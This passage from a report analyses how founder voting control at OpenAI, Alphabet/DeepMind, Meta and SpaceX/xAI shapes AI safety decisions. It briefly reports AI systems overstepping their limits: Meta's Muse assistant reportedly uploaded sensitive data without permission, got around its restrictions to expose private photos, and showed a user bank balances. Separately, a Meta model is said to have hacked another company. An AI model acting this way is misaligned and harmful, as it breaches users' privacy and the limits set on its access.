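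At OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September, Altman said that going public while the models are changing so rapidly could push the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. Founders make a similar argument for super-voting shares. But staying private does not remove investors' influence. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*, and private investors pressed for Altman's return in 2023.

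Altman owns no OpenAI stock directly and has only a tiny indirect interest through an old Y Combinator investment. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) summarises an interview in which he called turning down equity a mistake that had damaged trust in him. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true" than money. Brockman does own stock, worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026 according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake*. At a valuation of $840 billion, that is about 3.6% of the company, far too little for control unless his shares carried extra voting rights.

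Altman said in the same interview that the nonprofit would still govern OpenAI after a listing, and Dina's account does not mention special votes for him. OpenAI has not published the terms of its filing, so it could still propose such votes. If those votes narrowed the Foundation's rights, OpenAI would have to notify both attorneys general first.

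## Google and DeepMind: a laboratory's founders under a parent's controlling founders

At Google, unlike at OpenAI, the founders hold a majority of the votes but do not run the company. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google in 1998, together control its parent company, Alphabet. Sundar Pichai, a professional manager, is chief executive of both.

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, grew out of DeepMind, a London laboratory. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the laboratory and sold it to Google in 2014. They asked for safety promises at the sale and later for partial independence, so their experience tests how long promises made to founders last under a new owner.

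### Alphabet's three classes of shares

Alphabet has two classes of shares that trade on the stock market and a third, Class B, that insiders almost entirely own. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, gives these figures for 6 April 2026:

| Class | Votes per share | Percentage of all shares | Percentage of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 48.1% | 41.1% |
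| B | 10 | 6.9% | 58.9% |
| C | 0 | 45.0% | 0% |

On that date Page had 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, a combined 52.7%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The investment firm BlackRock, the largest outside holder listed, had 2.5%. Brin owns only about 5.9% of the company's stock, counting the Class C shares reported in Alphabet's *Director's Dealing 2026* (2026).

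Class C shares help the founders keep control. Alphabet uses them for staff stock awards, which reduce the founders' percentage of the company but not of the votes. The founders lose votes when they sell Class B shares, which become Class A shares when sold. Page and Brin would lose their joint majority of the votes after selling about 71 million of their 748 million Class B shares.

Neither founder has a majority alone. If they disagreed about a director, the other shareholders would decide the result.

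### Control held in reserve

Page and Brin could replace Alphabet's whole board at one annual meeting. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, all ten directors stand for election every year, and each needs a majority of the voting power present. At the meeting of 5 June 2026, the two founders held about 60% of the votes that counted towards the result.

Page and Brin don't seem to use this power much. They and Pichai make up the board's executive committee, which did not meet in 2025. Both founders are directors and employees, each with a salary of $1, but neither is among the senior executives whose pay Alphabet reports. Pichai therefore makes the ordinary safety decisions or delegates them. But he and the other directors know that the founders elect them, so the founders may not need a formal vote to get their way.

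Outside shareholders want to end this arrangement, which Page and Brin defended in a letter to investors when Google listed in 2004. In a recurring proposal, reproduced in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, they ask the board to move to one vote per share within about seven years. The proposal received 31.1% of the vote in June 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that it would have received 95.9% without the Class B shares. Alphabet does not publish results by class, so the estimate assumes that every Class B share voted with the board.

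The same method gives a different result for the AI proposals. A proposal to write AI oversight into the audit committee's charter received 3.7% of the vote, or an estimated 11.5% without Class B. Without Class B, a proposal for a report on AI-generated misinformation would have received an estimated 28.6%, and one on oversight of the data used in AI 37.6%. All three would have failed even if Page and Brin had held no super-voting shares. Some large investors do want more oversight. Fortune reported in June 2026 that the world's largest sovereign wealth fund was backing a push for more oversight of how governments use Google's AI and cloud technology. But as far as these votes show, most of Alphabet's outside shareholders want more power over the company but don't want to use it for AI safety.

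### What DeepMind's founders asked for

When DeepMind's founders sold the company, they got Google to agree to set up an ethics board and to accept a limit on military work. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until he resigned in June 2026, quotes Hassabis in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* as saying that the sale agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology.

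Neither safeguard took away Google's power to choose who ran DeepMind. The ethics board could have checked that power if it had been independent and able to veto projects, but DeepMind would not say who sat on it. The military clause restricted what Google could do with the technology. But if Google broke it, the people with the best claim to object would be the former owners, who now worked for Google. They could try to sue their employer or resign.

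The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out among their proposals. Other owners would then have held some of DeepMind's shares, and Alphabet would have given up part of any future profits. Alphabet would also have lost the power to elect DeepMind's directors if it kept less than half the votes.

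Another proposal was a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, which could have required Alphabet to give up more. Without shares in DeepMind, Alphabet would have needed contracts to secure any rights over DeepMind's work, such as a licence to use its models. Much like Microsoft with OpenAI in 2023, Alphabet would have been funding a laboratory whose leaders it could not dismiss.

Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told staff that the effort was over and that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and Google's use of it. Most of the board's members would be senior Google executives, who would have to oppose their own employer's plans to object to a profitable project. Alphabet therefore gave up almost no control.

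Alphabet had good commercial reasons to refuse DeepMind independence. It was paying for the research, and a separate DeepMind might have withheld its results or worked with a competitor. Alphabet's control became more valuable after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In April 2023, to speed up its response, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, a merger that an independent DeepMind could have rejected.

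Page was Alphabet's chief executive until December 2019, and Pichai held the post when the talks ended. Page and Brin had enough votes throughout to insist on a separation, so they are partly responsible for the outcome, whoever made the final decision.

Hassabis later described the failure as a change of method. He told his biographer, in remarks that Turner quotes, that he had first wanted a "trustless" way to ensure safety, one that would work even if nobody trusted Google. He decided instead to build trust with the company's leaders so that he would have a say when safety questions came up.

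### The pledge against weapons and surveillance

Google had made a broader promise in 2018, after employees protested against its work for the American military. In its AI principles, it pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google wrote these principles itself and could change them without anyone else's permission.

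On 4 February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, but said in a later interview that nothing about the principles had changed. Turner pointed out the contradiction on an internal channel, where many colleagues said they were disappointed.

The change mattered in 2026, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, which would permit autonomous weapons and mass surveillance wherever the law did. Anthropic, in which Google owns a stake, refused. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for a contract with limits and ways to enforce them, and sent it to Hassabis. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an answer. A few weeks later Google signed a deal that reportedly had fewer restrictions than OpenAI's.

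Google's employees had much less influence than OpenAI's had in November 2023. According to Turner's longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), about 250 people signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose a deal. Turner had concluded that Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary engineers resigned but might listen to a few people it could not replace. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but Turner doubts that he threatened to leave. In its *Google DeepMind* coverage in May 2026, Fortune wrote that an employee revolt had once made Google back away from military contracts, but that the staff's leverage now appeared limited. DeepMind's workers in Britain voted that month to form a union.

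Page and Brin's part in these decisions is much less clear than Hassabis's. Turner's article criticises several powerful people by name but mentions neither founder. The omission is weak evidence of what they did, because Turner, as a research scientist, would not normally hear what the founders told Pichai. They could have allowed the change to the principles by doing nothing. They could also have protected Pichai from any investor who complained that the old pledge was losing Google military contracts.

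Turner's account is good evidence of his own dealings with Hassabis and Dean, but weaker evidence about the contract, because he takes its terms from press reports. He wrote about the contract after resigning in protest. He also accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

### Brin's return to AI work

Brin gave up his executive post at the same time as Page, but by 2023 he was back at Google's offices several days a week, working with the researchers building Gemini. In a February 2025 memo, he urged the Gemini staff to work about 60 hours a week. He wrote that the final race to AGI had begun, and complained that Google's products had too many filters and that the company did not trust its users enough.

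Brin's memo is the most direct evidence of what a controlling founder at Google wants from its AI models, which is speed and fewer restrictions. The memo did not order a release or cancel a safety test, but Brin's votes make his advice harder for a manager to ignore than another employee's. He sent it in the same month that Google changed its principles, but the timing is not enough to connect him with the change, and filters in consumer products are a separate matter from military contracts.

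### Would DeepMind have been safer with its own votes?

Turner thinks Hassabis achieved too little by having a say in decisions. If Hassabis could not get a single binding limit into the Pentagon contract, Turner argues, it is hard to see when he would. Turner wants binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve.

Hassabis's influence also depended on his job as chief executive of Google DeepMind, which he left in August 2026 to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the unit's chief technology officer, would run it and report to Pichai. Hassabis said he wanted time for the big picture. He may still have a lot of influence, but he no longer runs the unit day to day, and Kavukcuoglu does not automatically inherit whatever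 trust Hassabis built with Google's leaders.

A veto over military uses, or the right to appoint some of DeepMind's directors, would have been harder to remove. Google would have had to negotiate with whoever held the right, and a refusal would probably have become public. But OpenAI's nonprofit board had stronger rights than these in 2023 and still had to reinstate Altman. DeepMind also depended on Google for money and computing power, and its founders might have given up their rights for more of both.

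Having a large parent may also help safety. Alphabet made a profit of $132 billion in 2025, mostly from older businesses such as search and advertising, so it can afford to delay a model more easily than a company that sells little besides AI. Seven of its ten directors are independent. In October 2025 the board set up a committee on risk and compliance, though it met only once that year. In June 2026 Google DeepMind published a plan to protect itself from its own AI agents if they went rogue, Fortune reported. Professional managers might slow down a founder who wants fewer filters, since they have to deal with the lawsuits and regulators if something goes wrong.

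Those managers have reasons to hurry too. In March 2026, Alphabet gave Pichai a stock award that includes performance shares with a target value of $126 million. Their payout depends on how Alphabet's stock performs against that of other large companies. Google was also under professional managers when it dropped its pledge.

Dean left Google in August 2026, after 27 years there, to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation in which Google will invest. No public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon contract. He told the New York Times that outside a public company he could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests, according to Axios. In principle, Page and Brin's majority already gave Google that freedom, but Dean evidently did not think he could rely on it.

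## Meta: Mark Zuckerberg's voting majority and AI safety decisions

Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook in 2004 and is still chairman and chief executive of the company, now called Meta. Unlike Page and Brin at Alphabet, he has a majority of the votes by himself. Meta also owns Instagram and WhatsApp, and it developed the Llama family of AI models, which it has since replaced with one called Muse.

### 60.8% of the votes and 13.5% of the company

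Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) counts 2,196.0 million Class A and 342.4 million Class B shares on 1 April 2026. Zuckerberg controlled 341.8 million of the Class B shares and 0.6 million Class A shares that belong to a charitable research organisation. In millions of votes, his share of the total was

$$\frac{10 \times 341.82 + 0.64}{10 \times 342.38 + 2196.05} = \frac{3418.9}{5619.8} \approx 60.8\%.$$

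Zuckerberg has no financial interest in the charity's shares, so his ownership stake is 341.8 million of Meta's 2,538.4 million shares, or about 13.5%. His share of the votes is 47 percentage points higher. BlackRock, the largest outside holder listed, has 2.8% of the votes.

Meta could issue another 1.2 billion Class A shares, almost half its existing share count, before Zuckerberg fell below 50% of the votes. Alternatively, he could sell about 110 million of his Class B shares and keep control with roughly 9% of the company, if the shares he sells become Class A shares.

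All twelve directors stand for election every year. Eleven are independent, although Meta is allowed to have fewer because it is a controlled company. But they need Zuckerberg's support to keep their seats. In 2026 John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, won re-election with 82.7% of the vote. Without Zuckerberg's votes he would have had 44.6%, according to *Meta AGM Results*, an analysis in the Mr. CorpGov newsletter.

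### How outside shareholders voted in 2026

Meta does not report its voting results by class of share, but Zuckerberg's votes can be inferred from the totals. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that nearly all the Class B shares were represented at the annual meeting of 27 May. The proposal for one vote per share received 1,312.7 million votes in favour and 3,647.7 million against, with 8.3 million abstentions. If Zuckerberg cast all his 3,418.9 million votes the same way, he must have voted against, because only that total is large enough to include them. The same is true of every other shareholder proposal that day.

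If $F$ is the number of votes for a proposal, $A$ the number against and $Z$ the number that Zuckerberg controlled, then support among the other shareholders was

$$\frac{F}{F + A - Z}.$$

For the equal voting proposal, the formula gives 1,312.7 divided by 1,541.5, or 85.2%. The table applies the formula to five proposals, with votes in millions. *Meta AGM Results* reaches the same percentages.

| Proposal | For | Against | Against, without Zuckerberg | Official support | Support without Zuckerberg |
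|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 1,312.7 | 3,647.7 | 228.8 | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Results by share class | 998.8 | 3,964.0 | 545.1 | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on the use of data in AI | 503.7 | 4,446.9 | 1,028.1 | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data-protection assessment of AI chatbots | 327.5 | 4,629.4 | 1,210.6 | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on tying executives' pay to child safety | 169.2 | 4,777.0 | 1,358.1 | 3.4% | 11.1% |

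Zuckerberg's votes therefore defeated equal voting and the disclosure of results by class, but the AI and child-safety proposals would have failed even without them. The pattern at Alphabet is the same. Shareholders may see little point in supporting a proposal that Zuckerberg will defeat, but that cannot explain the difference in support, because equal voting was also certain to fail. Supporters of equal voting say it won 84% of the outside vote in 2024, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, and 88% in 2025.

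The low votes don't prove that investors are indifferent to AI safety, because the AI proposals were about data and privacy. None of the proposals covered how Meta tests its most capable models or decides whether to release them. The board also told shareholders that its audit and privacy committee already oversaw the use of data in AI. Investors have sometimes been more willing to support proposals about harm to the public. ICCR (2026), a coalition of activist investors, published a calculation that one human-rights proposal won more than 46% of the outside vote in 2025.

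### The case for letting Zuckerberg ignore the market

Meta's directors say the share structure lets them and the managers focus on the long term. They also cite studies in which companies with multiple share classes performed well. Meta's recent history gives this defence some support. In 2022 its shares lost almost two thirds of their value while Zuckerberg was spending heavily on virtual reality and the advertising business was slowing. Investors at an ordinary company might have replaced him or forced him to drop the project. He kept the project, and in 2025 the division behind it still accounted for 18% of Meta's costs, or about $21 billion.

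Even so, Zuckerberg made some concessions to investors. He cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022 and promised a "year of efficiency", and the share price recovered in 2023. He owns a large stake himself, and Meta pays its executives mostly in stock, so a falling share price can put pressure on him without a shareholder vote.

Zuckerberg used the same freedom to spend on AI. In April 2025, Meta raised its planned capital spending for the year to between $64 billion and $72 billion. In June, he combined its AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, after Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Wang's company, Scale AI. The lab aims to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Meta's shares fell sharply that October, and supporters of equal voting attributed a $214 billion loss in market value to alarm over AI spending.

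These decisions are public, and Zuckerberg announced or defended many of them himself. There is less evidence about why Meta delayed Behemoth, the largest of its planned Llama 4 models. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the company was struggling to improve the model and feared it would not match Meta's public claims about it. PYMNTS's *Meta Delays Rollout of Behemoth AI Model Amid Performance Concerns* summarises that report, which contains no indication that the delay was related to safety.

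In 2022 and 2025, Zuckerberg's control let him make expensive investments that the market disliked. He could use the same protection to delay a dangerous model, but the directors' defence is about the company's performance, not safety.

### From open Llama to closed Muse, and partly back

Zuckerberg was once the best-known defender of open release among the heads of large AI companies. In 2024 he wrote that open source was necessary for a positive future with AI, partly because it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Fortune (2025) contrasted that essay with his July 2025 letter, which warned of the risks of superintelligence and said Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

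Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new laboratory, in April 2026 without publishing the weights. Zuckerberg's letter suggests that safety was the reason, but Meta also had a commercial reason. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had not taken the same open approach. Publishing the weights of a better model would have let competitors learn from it for free. The public evidence does not show which reason mattered more.

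On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer. It also promised to publish the weights of a version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Users can download and alter Glimmer, but they do not get everything that went into making it, as The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* points out. Meta's policy is now to decide model by model whether to publish weights.

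Zuckerberg set out his reasons in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". In *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, Griffin and Wagner (2026) quote him rejecting the argument that the dangers of AI justify "an extreme concentration of power". The essay appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

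Open release reduces Zuckerberg's power somewhat, because Meta loses control over how people use the model. But he still controls the decision to publish, which he cannot undo if he is wrong about a model's dangers. His argument about the balance of power therefore applies to the use of AI after release but not to his own position at Meta.

In the same announcement, Zuckerberg said that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases met them. This could be an important check, since it would give the board a regular part in releases. If he meant the board of directors, its members could refuse a release, but he elects them and could replace them at the next annual meeting.

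### What Meta delayed when it delayed Muse

On 15 September 2026, Zuckerberg wrote in a post that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security. He said that Meta had not first asked other companies to do the same, and that the delay was "clearly the right thing for people and for us". The post played down the need for an industry-wide slowdown. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces it in full.

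Meta delayed Muse, an assistant that can send emails, book travel and make payments for its user. Some news reports, including ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), took it to be an AI model, but the model, Muse Spark, had come out in April. The delay concerned the privacy and security of a consumer product, which is a narrower question than whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

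Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, also described the delay. He said that the company had put off the launch in April to make the assistant more secure, and that the assistant now met Meta's minimum requirements. His account is in NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, a syndicated Reuters story from launch day, 8 September. Neither he nor Zuckerberg said who had made the decision to delay.

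In internal posts that Reuters saw, employees were still reporting in the week of the launch that the Muse assistant had uploaded sensitive information without permission. In one case, they said, it got around its restrictions and exposed a person's private photographs. Meta did not immediately comment on these incidents.

By November people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times, and Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described a new set of internal posts about more problems. Muse gave one employee the balances of two bank accounts, although he had never discussed banking with it, and he feared that they were someone else's. It reminded another to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she did not recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse could read notifications on Android phones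 by default.

Meta gave up several months of sales by delaying the assistant, and the extra work may have improved it. But the company launched it while its own staff were reporting serious privacy failures. The delay is good evidence that Meta will postpone a launch, but weaker evidence that it will wait until a product is safe.

Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta had committed the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people rather than racing to build AI that improves itself. His post gives no figures that would let outsiders check this.

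### What the child-safety cases reveal about Zuckerberg

Child safety is the best-documented example of how Zuckerberg weighs safety against growth, because lawsuits have forced Meta to hand over internal documents. Massachusetts sued Meta in 2023. According to the state's complaint, executives proposed banning Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery because they might harm young users, but Zuckerberg overruled them in April 2020. He wrote that there was demand for the filters and that he had seen no data showing they caused harm.

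The complaint also says that in 2021 Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked Zuckerberg for more staff to work on users' wellbeing, and that Zuckerberg did not respond for months. The plaintiff selected this material from Meta's files, but it still shows Zuckerberg intervening personally in a decision about a single product feature, which a shareholder without an executive job could hardly have done.

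An internal Meta document that became public in August 2025 allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage. Its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, but their approval doesn't show what Zuckerberg knew about them.

Documents from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta connect Zuckerberg more closely with chatbot policy. In messages made public in January 2026, employees wrote that they had pushed for a control to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that colleagues had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. This is a second-hand account of his views, and Meta accused the state of using evidence selectively.

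Activist shareholders have brought child-safety proposals to Meta's annual meetings for several years, but none has passed. State governments had more success. In 2023 a coalition of state attorneys general sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, hidden the risks, and illegally collected data about children under 13. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026, and Meta settled in the second week.

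News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) lists the other parties as 47 states, the District of Columbia and a handful of American territories. Reports differ on the amount. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) gives a maximum of $17 billion over ten years. In *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B*, de Andres and Alacaci (2026) report Meta's figures of about $12.7 billion for the states and $5.3 billion more that depends on similar measures and payments by TikTok and YouTube. The agreement needed a judge's approval.

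Meta denied the states' allegations, and the settlement ended the trial without a verdict, but the company agreed to many changes. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must also stop offering cosmetic-surgery filters to minors, so the states obtained for young users much of what Zuckerberg had refused his executives in 2020.

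An independent auditor will have broad access to Meta's information and can talk directly to the attorneys general. No Meta shareholder has comparable power, and Zuckerberg cannot vote the auditor out. The terms NPR describes cover social media, not AI models, but an auditor who reports to a public authority could do the same job at a frontier developer.

The money is a weaker restraint. If Meta paid $17 billion in ten equal annual instalments, each would be about 2% of its 2025 operating profit of $83.3 billion. Through his stake, Zuckerberg would bear about $2.4 billion of an $18 billion payment. The other shareholders would bear the remaining $15.6 billion, although they could not have outvoted him on any of the decisions that led to the lawsuit.

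Competition also shaped the settlement. Some limits become stricter if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar ones. For example, the two-hour default would drop to one hour. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the plan's success depended on every other platform following Meta's lead. Three weeks later, in his post about Muse, Zuckerberg argued that each AI company could take safety measures without waiting for the others. Meta's experience with social media suggests that acting alone is harder when a safety measure makes people use a product less.

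### What shareholders' lawsuits have achieved

Lawsuits have limited Zuckerberg's control at least once. In 2016 Facebook planned to issue a new class of non-voting shares, which would have let him give away or sell most of his stock without losing his voting majority. Shareholders sued in Delaware, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, shortly before he was due to testify. As a result, he would still lose control if he sold too many shares.

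A derivative suit over Facebook's handling of users' data ended in a settlement, with no ruling on Zuckerberg's conduct. The shareholders accused the directors of failing to supervise him and Sheryl Sandberg, his former deputy, and sought about $8 billion for the company. The trial began in July 2025, and the two sides settled on its second day. The settlement was $190 million. Supporters of equal voting call it the second-largest of its kind in Meta's proxy statement, but it was less than 0.1% of Meta's revenue for the year.

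In a third case, McRitchie v. Zuckerberg, a shareholder argued that Meta's directors should consider the damage its business does to the wider economy, because most investors own stock in many companies. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2024, holding that the directors owe their duty to shareholders as investors in Meta, not as owners of other companies. On that reasoning, shareholders could not sue over an AI release merely because it had lowered the value of their other investments.

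## xAI and SpaceX: Elon Musk's control and the safety of Grok

Elon Musk has a larger share of the votes at SpaceX than Zuckerberg has at Meta, and SpaceX's charter and bylaws give other shareholders fewer ways to challenge him. SpaceX has owned xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, since February 2026. Grok's failures have been unusually public because it posts its replies to users on Musk's social network, X, where others can see them.

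### From xAI to SpaceX

Musk started xAI in 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI's board, and said it would be a safer alternative to OpenAI. He registered it in Nevada as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024 without announcing it. The report relied on state records, so it is probably right. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for turning a charity into a business.

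Giving up the status probably had little effect on Grok, because Musk hardly needed protection from xAI's other shareholders. But xAI did drop a legal duty to weigh the public's interests.

Musk then combined his companies. xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed shortly before its listing, treats both purchases as deals between businesses under common control, meaning that Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. The Motley Fool's *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* (2026) calls the second purchase a seemingly great deal for xAI that significantly diluted SpaceX's existing shareholders.

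The purchase also weakened one outside check on xAI. Investors who dislike how Musk runs Grok can no longer refuse to fund xAI without also staying out of SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses.

### How many votes Musk has

SpaceX listed on 12 June 2026. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Fortune (2026) had reported in February that SpaceX was considering this kind of structure, which Musk had earlier suggested for Tesla.

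The best figure for Musk's share of the votes in SpaceX is 82.3%, although published figures run from about 82% to 88%. SpaceX estimated in its filing of 3 June that he would have 82.4% after the listing, or 82.3% if the underwriters used their option to buy extra shares. The final prospectus of 12 June repeats both figures, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). The underwriters evidently used the option, because the basic offering was worth $75 billion and SpaceX raised $85.7 billion. Reuters' *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026) also puts his share at more than 82% since the listing.

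Some of the higher figures for Musk's voting power describe SpaceX before its IPO. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*, for example, gave roughly 85% in May. The highest figure, 88.4%, comes from a letter in which investors wrote that the listing would raise his voting power from 85.1%. That claim does not match the cover of the filing they cited, and selling one-vote shares to others would normally lower his percentage.

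Musk owns 48.4% of SpaceX, counting shares he can obtain through options, so his share of the votes exceeds his ownership by about 34 percentage points. Zuckerberg's gap is 47 points. Musk would bear almost half of any fall in SpaceX's value, which gives him a strong financial reason to avoid an accident that damages the company. He has much less financial reason to avoid harm that falls on other people.

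Musk is unlikely to lose control if SpaceX issues more stock. Excluding the options, he has about 53 billion of the company's 64 billion votes. SpaceX could issue more than 40 billion new Class A shares, roughly three times its current total of all shares, before he lost his majority. In August it completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and The Motley Fool calculated that the deal would reduce his share of the votes by less than one percentage point. In 2017 Musk told OpenAI's other founders that his initial control there would fade as new investors joined.

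### What the charter takes away from shareholders and directors

Musk could keep control of the board even if he lost his majority of the overall vote. Class B shareholders vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, so they would choose six of ten. They keep this right as long as any Class B share exists. In an ordinary company, a founder who sold most of his shares would eventually lose the power to choose most of the board.

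Musk could elect most of the directors with about 3% of the company's stock. Mint reported that he owned around 94% of the Class B shares, which generally become Class A shares when their holder sells them. If the holders of the other 6% kept theirs, Musk would need to keep only slightly more than that to outvote them. He could therefore sell more than nine tenths of his Class B shares and all his Class A shares. If he relied only on Class B's ten votes per share, he would need about 9% of the company.

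The charter also makes Musk chief executive and chairman, and only Class B shareholders can remove him from those posts or from the board. SpaceX's directors therefore could not dismiss him even if they all agreed that he was about to release a dangerous model. Directors can usually dismiss a chief executive. Even Meta's directors have that power over Zuckerberg, and OpenAI's board used it against Altman.

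None of these rights has a time-based sunset clause, so ordinary shareholders have to wait for Musk to sell or give away his shares.

SpaceX also said it would use some of the exemptions from board-independence rules that controlled companies get. According to Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*, SpaceX still lists six independent directors. One of them, Ira Ehrenpreis, also chairs two committees of Tesla's board.

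Another clause in SpaceX's charter lets Musk compete with the company. Directors and officers must usually offer a business opportunity to the company before taking it for themselves, but the charter largely frees Musk from that duty. Tesla also works on AI, so Musk could move a promising project there. SpaceX's other shareholders would have few grounds to complain, and Tesla's board would then oversee the project.

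### Suing SpaceX or putting a question to the vote

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company bar derivative suits by shareholders who together hold less than a set percentage of its stock, up to 3%. SpaceX chose 3%, a stake worth about $53 billion at the listing price. To reach that threshold on their own, the members of the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of American pension funds and other large investors with about $5.2 trillion in total, would need to have put about 1% of their money into SpaceX and all join the same lawsuit.

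Tesla's history shows how large this change is. A shareholder with only nine Tesla shares sued over Musk's 2018 pay package and won, although Musk got the package back on appeal in late 2025. After losing at trial, Tesla also moved to Texas and restricted lawsuits to major shareholders.

Shareholders who reach 3% would still find it hard to win. Texas law presumes that directors and officers acted in good faith and on an informed basis. A shareholder must disprove at least part of that presumption and show that the breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Releasing a model after careless testing would probably not meet this standard.

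The same percentage applies to most shareholder proposals. The proposer must have held 3% of the voting shares for six months and must ask holders of at least 67% of the votes for support. All shareholders except Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so a proposer would have to ask Musk. At Alphabet and Meta, proposals on AI were certain to fail in 2026, but the results let outsiders estimate how many shareholders besides the controlling ones wanted more oversight. At SpaceX, a similar proposal would probably never reach a vote.

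SpaceX's bylaws also control where and how shareholders can sue. Almost every dispute must go to the Texas Business Court. If another court makes a final decision not to send a case there, private arbitrators decide it instead of a judge. Shareholders give up jury trials and cannot bring class actions, in which many people with small losses share the cost of one lawsuit.

Courts may strike down some of these rules. SpaceX acknowledged that its plan to send federal securities claims to a state court is untested, and that judges could reject the arbitration clause or the ban on class actions. A federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company, but shareholders could challenge it again.

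The bylaws restrict only shareholders. Regulators, employees and people harmed by Grok can still use the ordinary courts.

### The investors' objections and SpaceX's defence

In a letter to Musk and his board on 9 June, three days before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors asked SpaceX to sell a single class of shares with one vote each (*Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, 2026). If SpaceX refused, the Council wanted the extra votes to end within seven years of the listing unless shareholders of each class voted to keep them.

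The Council also asked for a substantially independent board, with an independent chair or a lead director with real authority, and for fully independent committees. It objected to the limits on shareholder lawsuits and proposals, and to Musk's freedom to compete with SpaceX. Its main complaint was that the combined terms would leave SpaceX's public shareholders with little power either to sue or to elect new directors. Investors who lack one of these powers can sometimes use the other. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Mint that SpaceX was "closing off every possible avenue for shareholders to have any influence at all".

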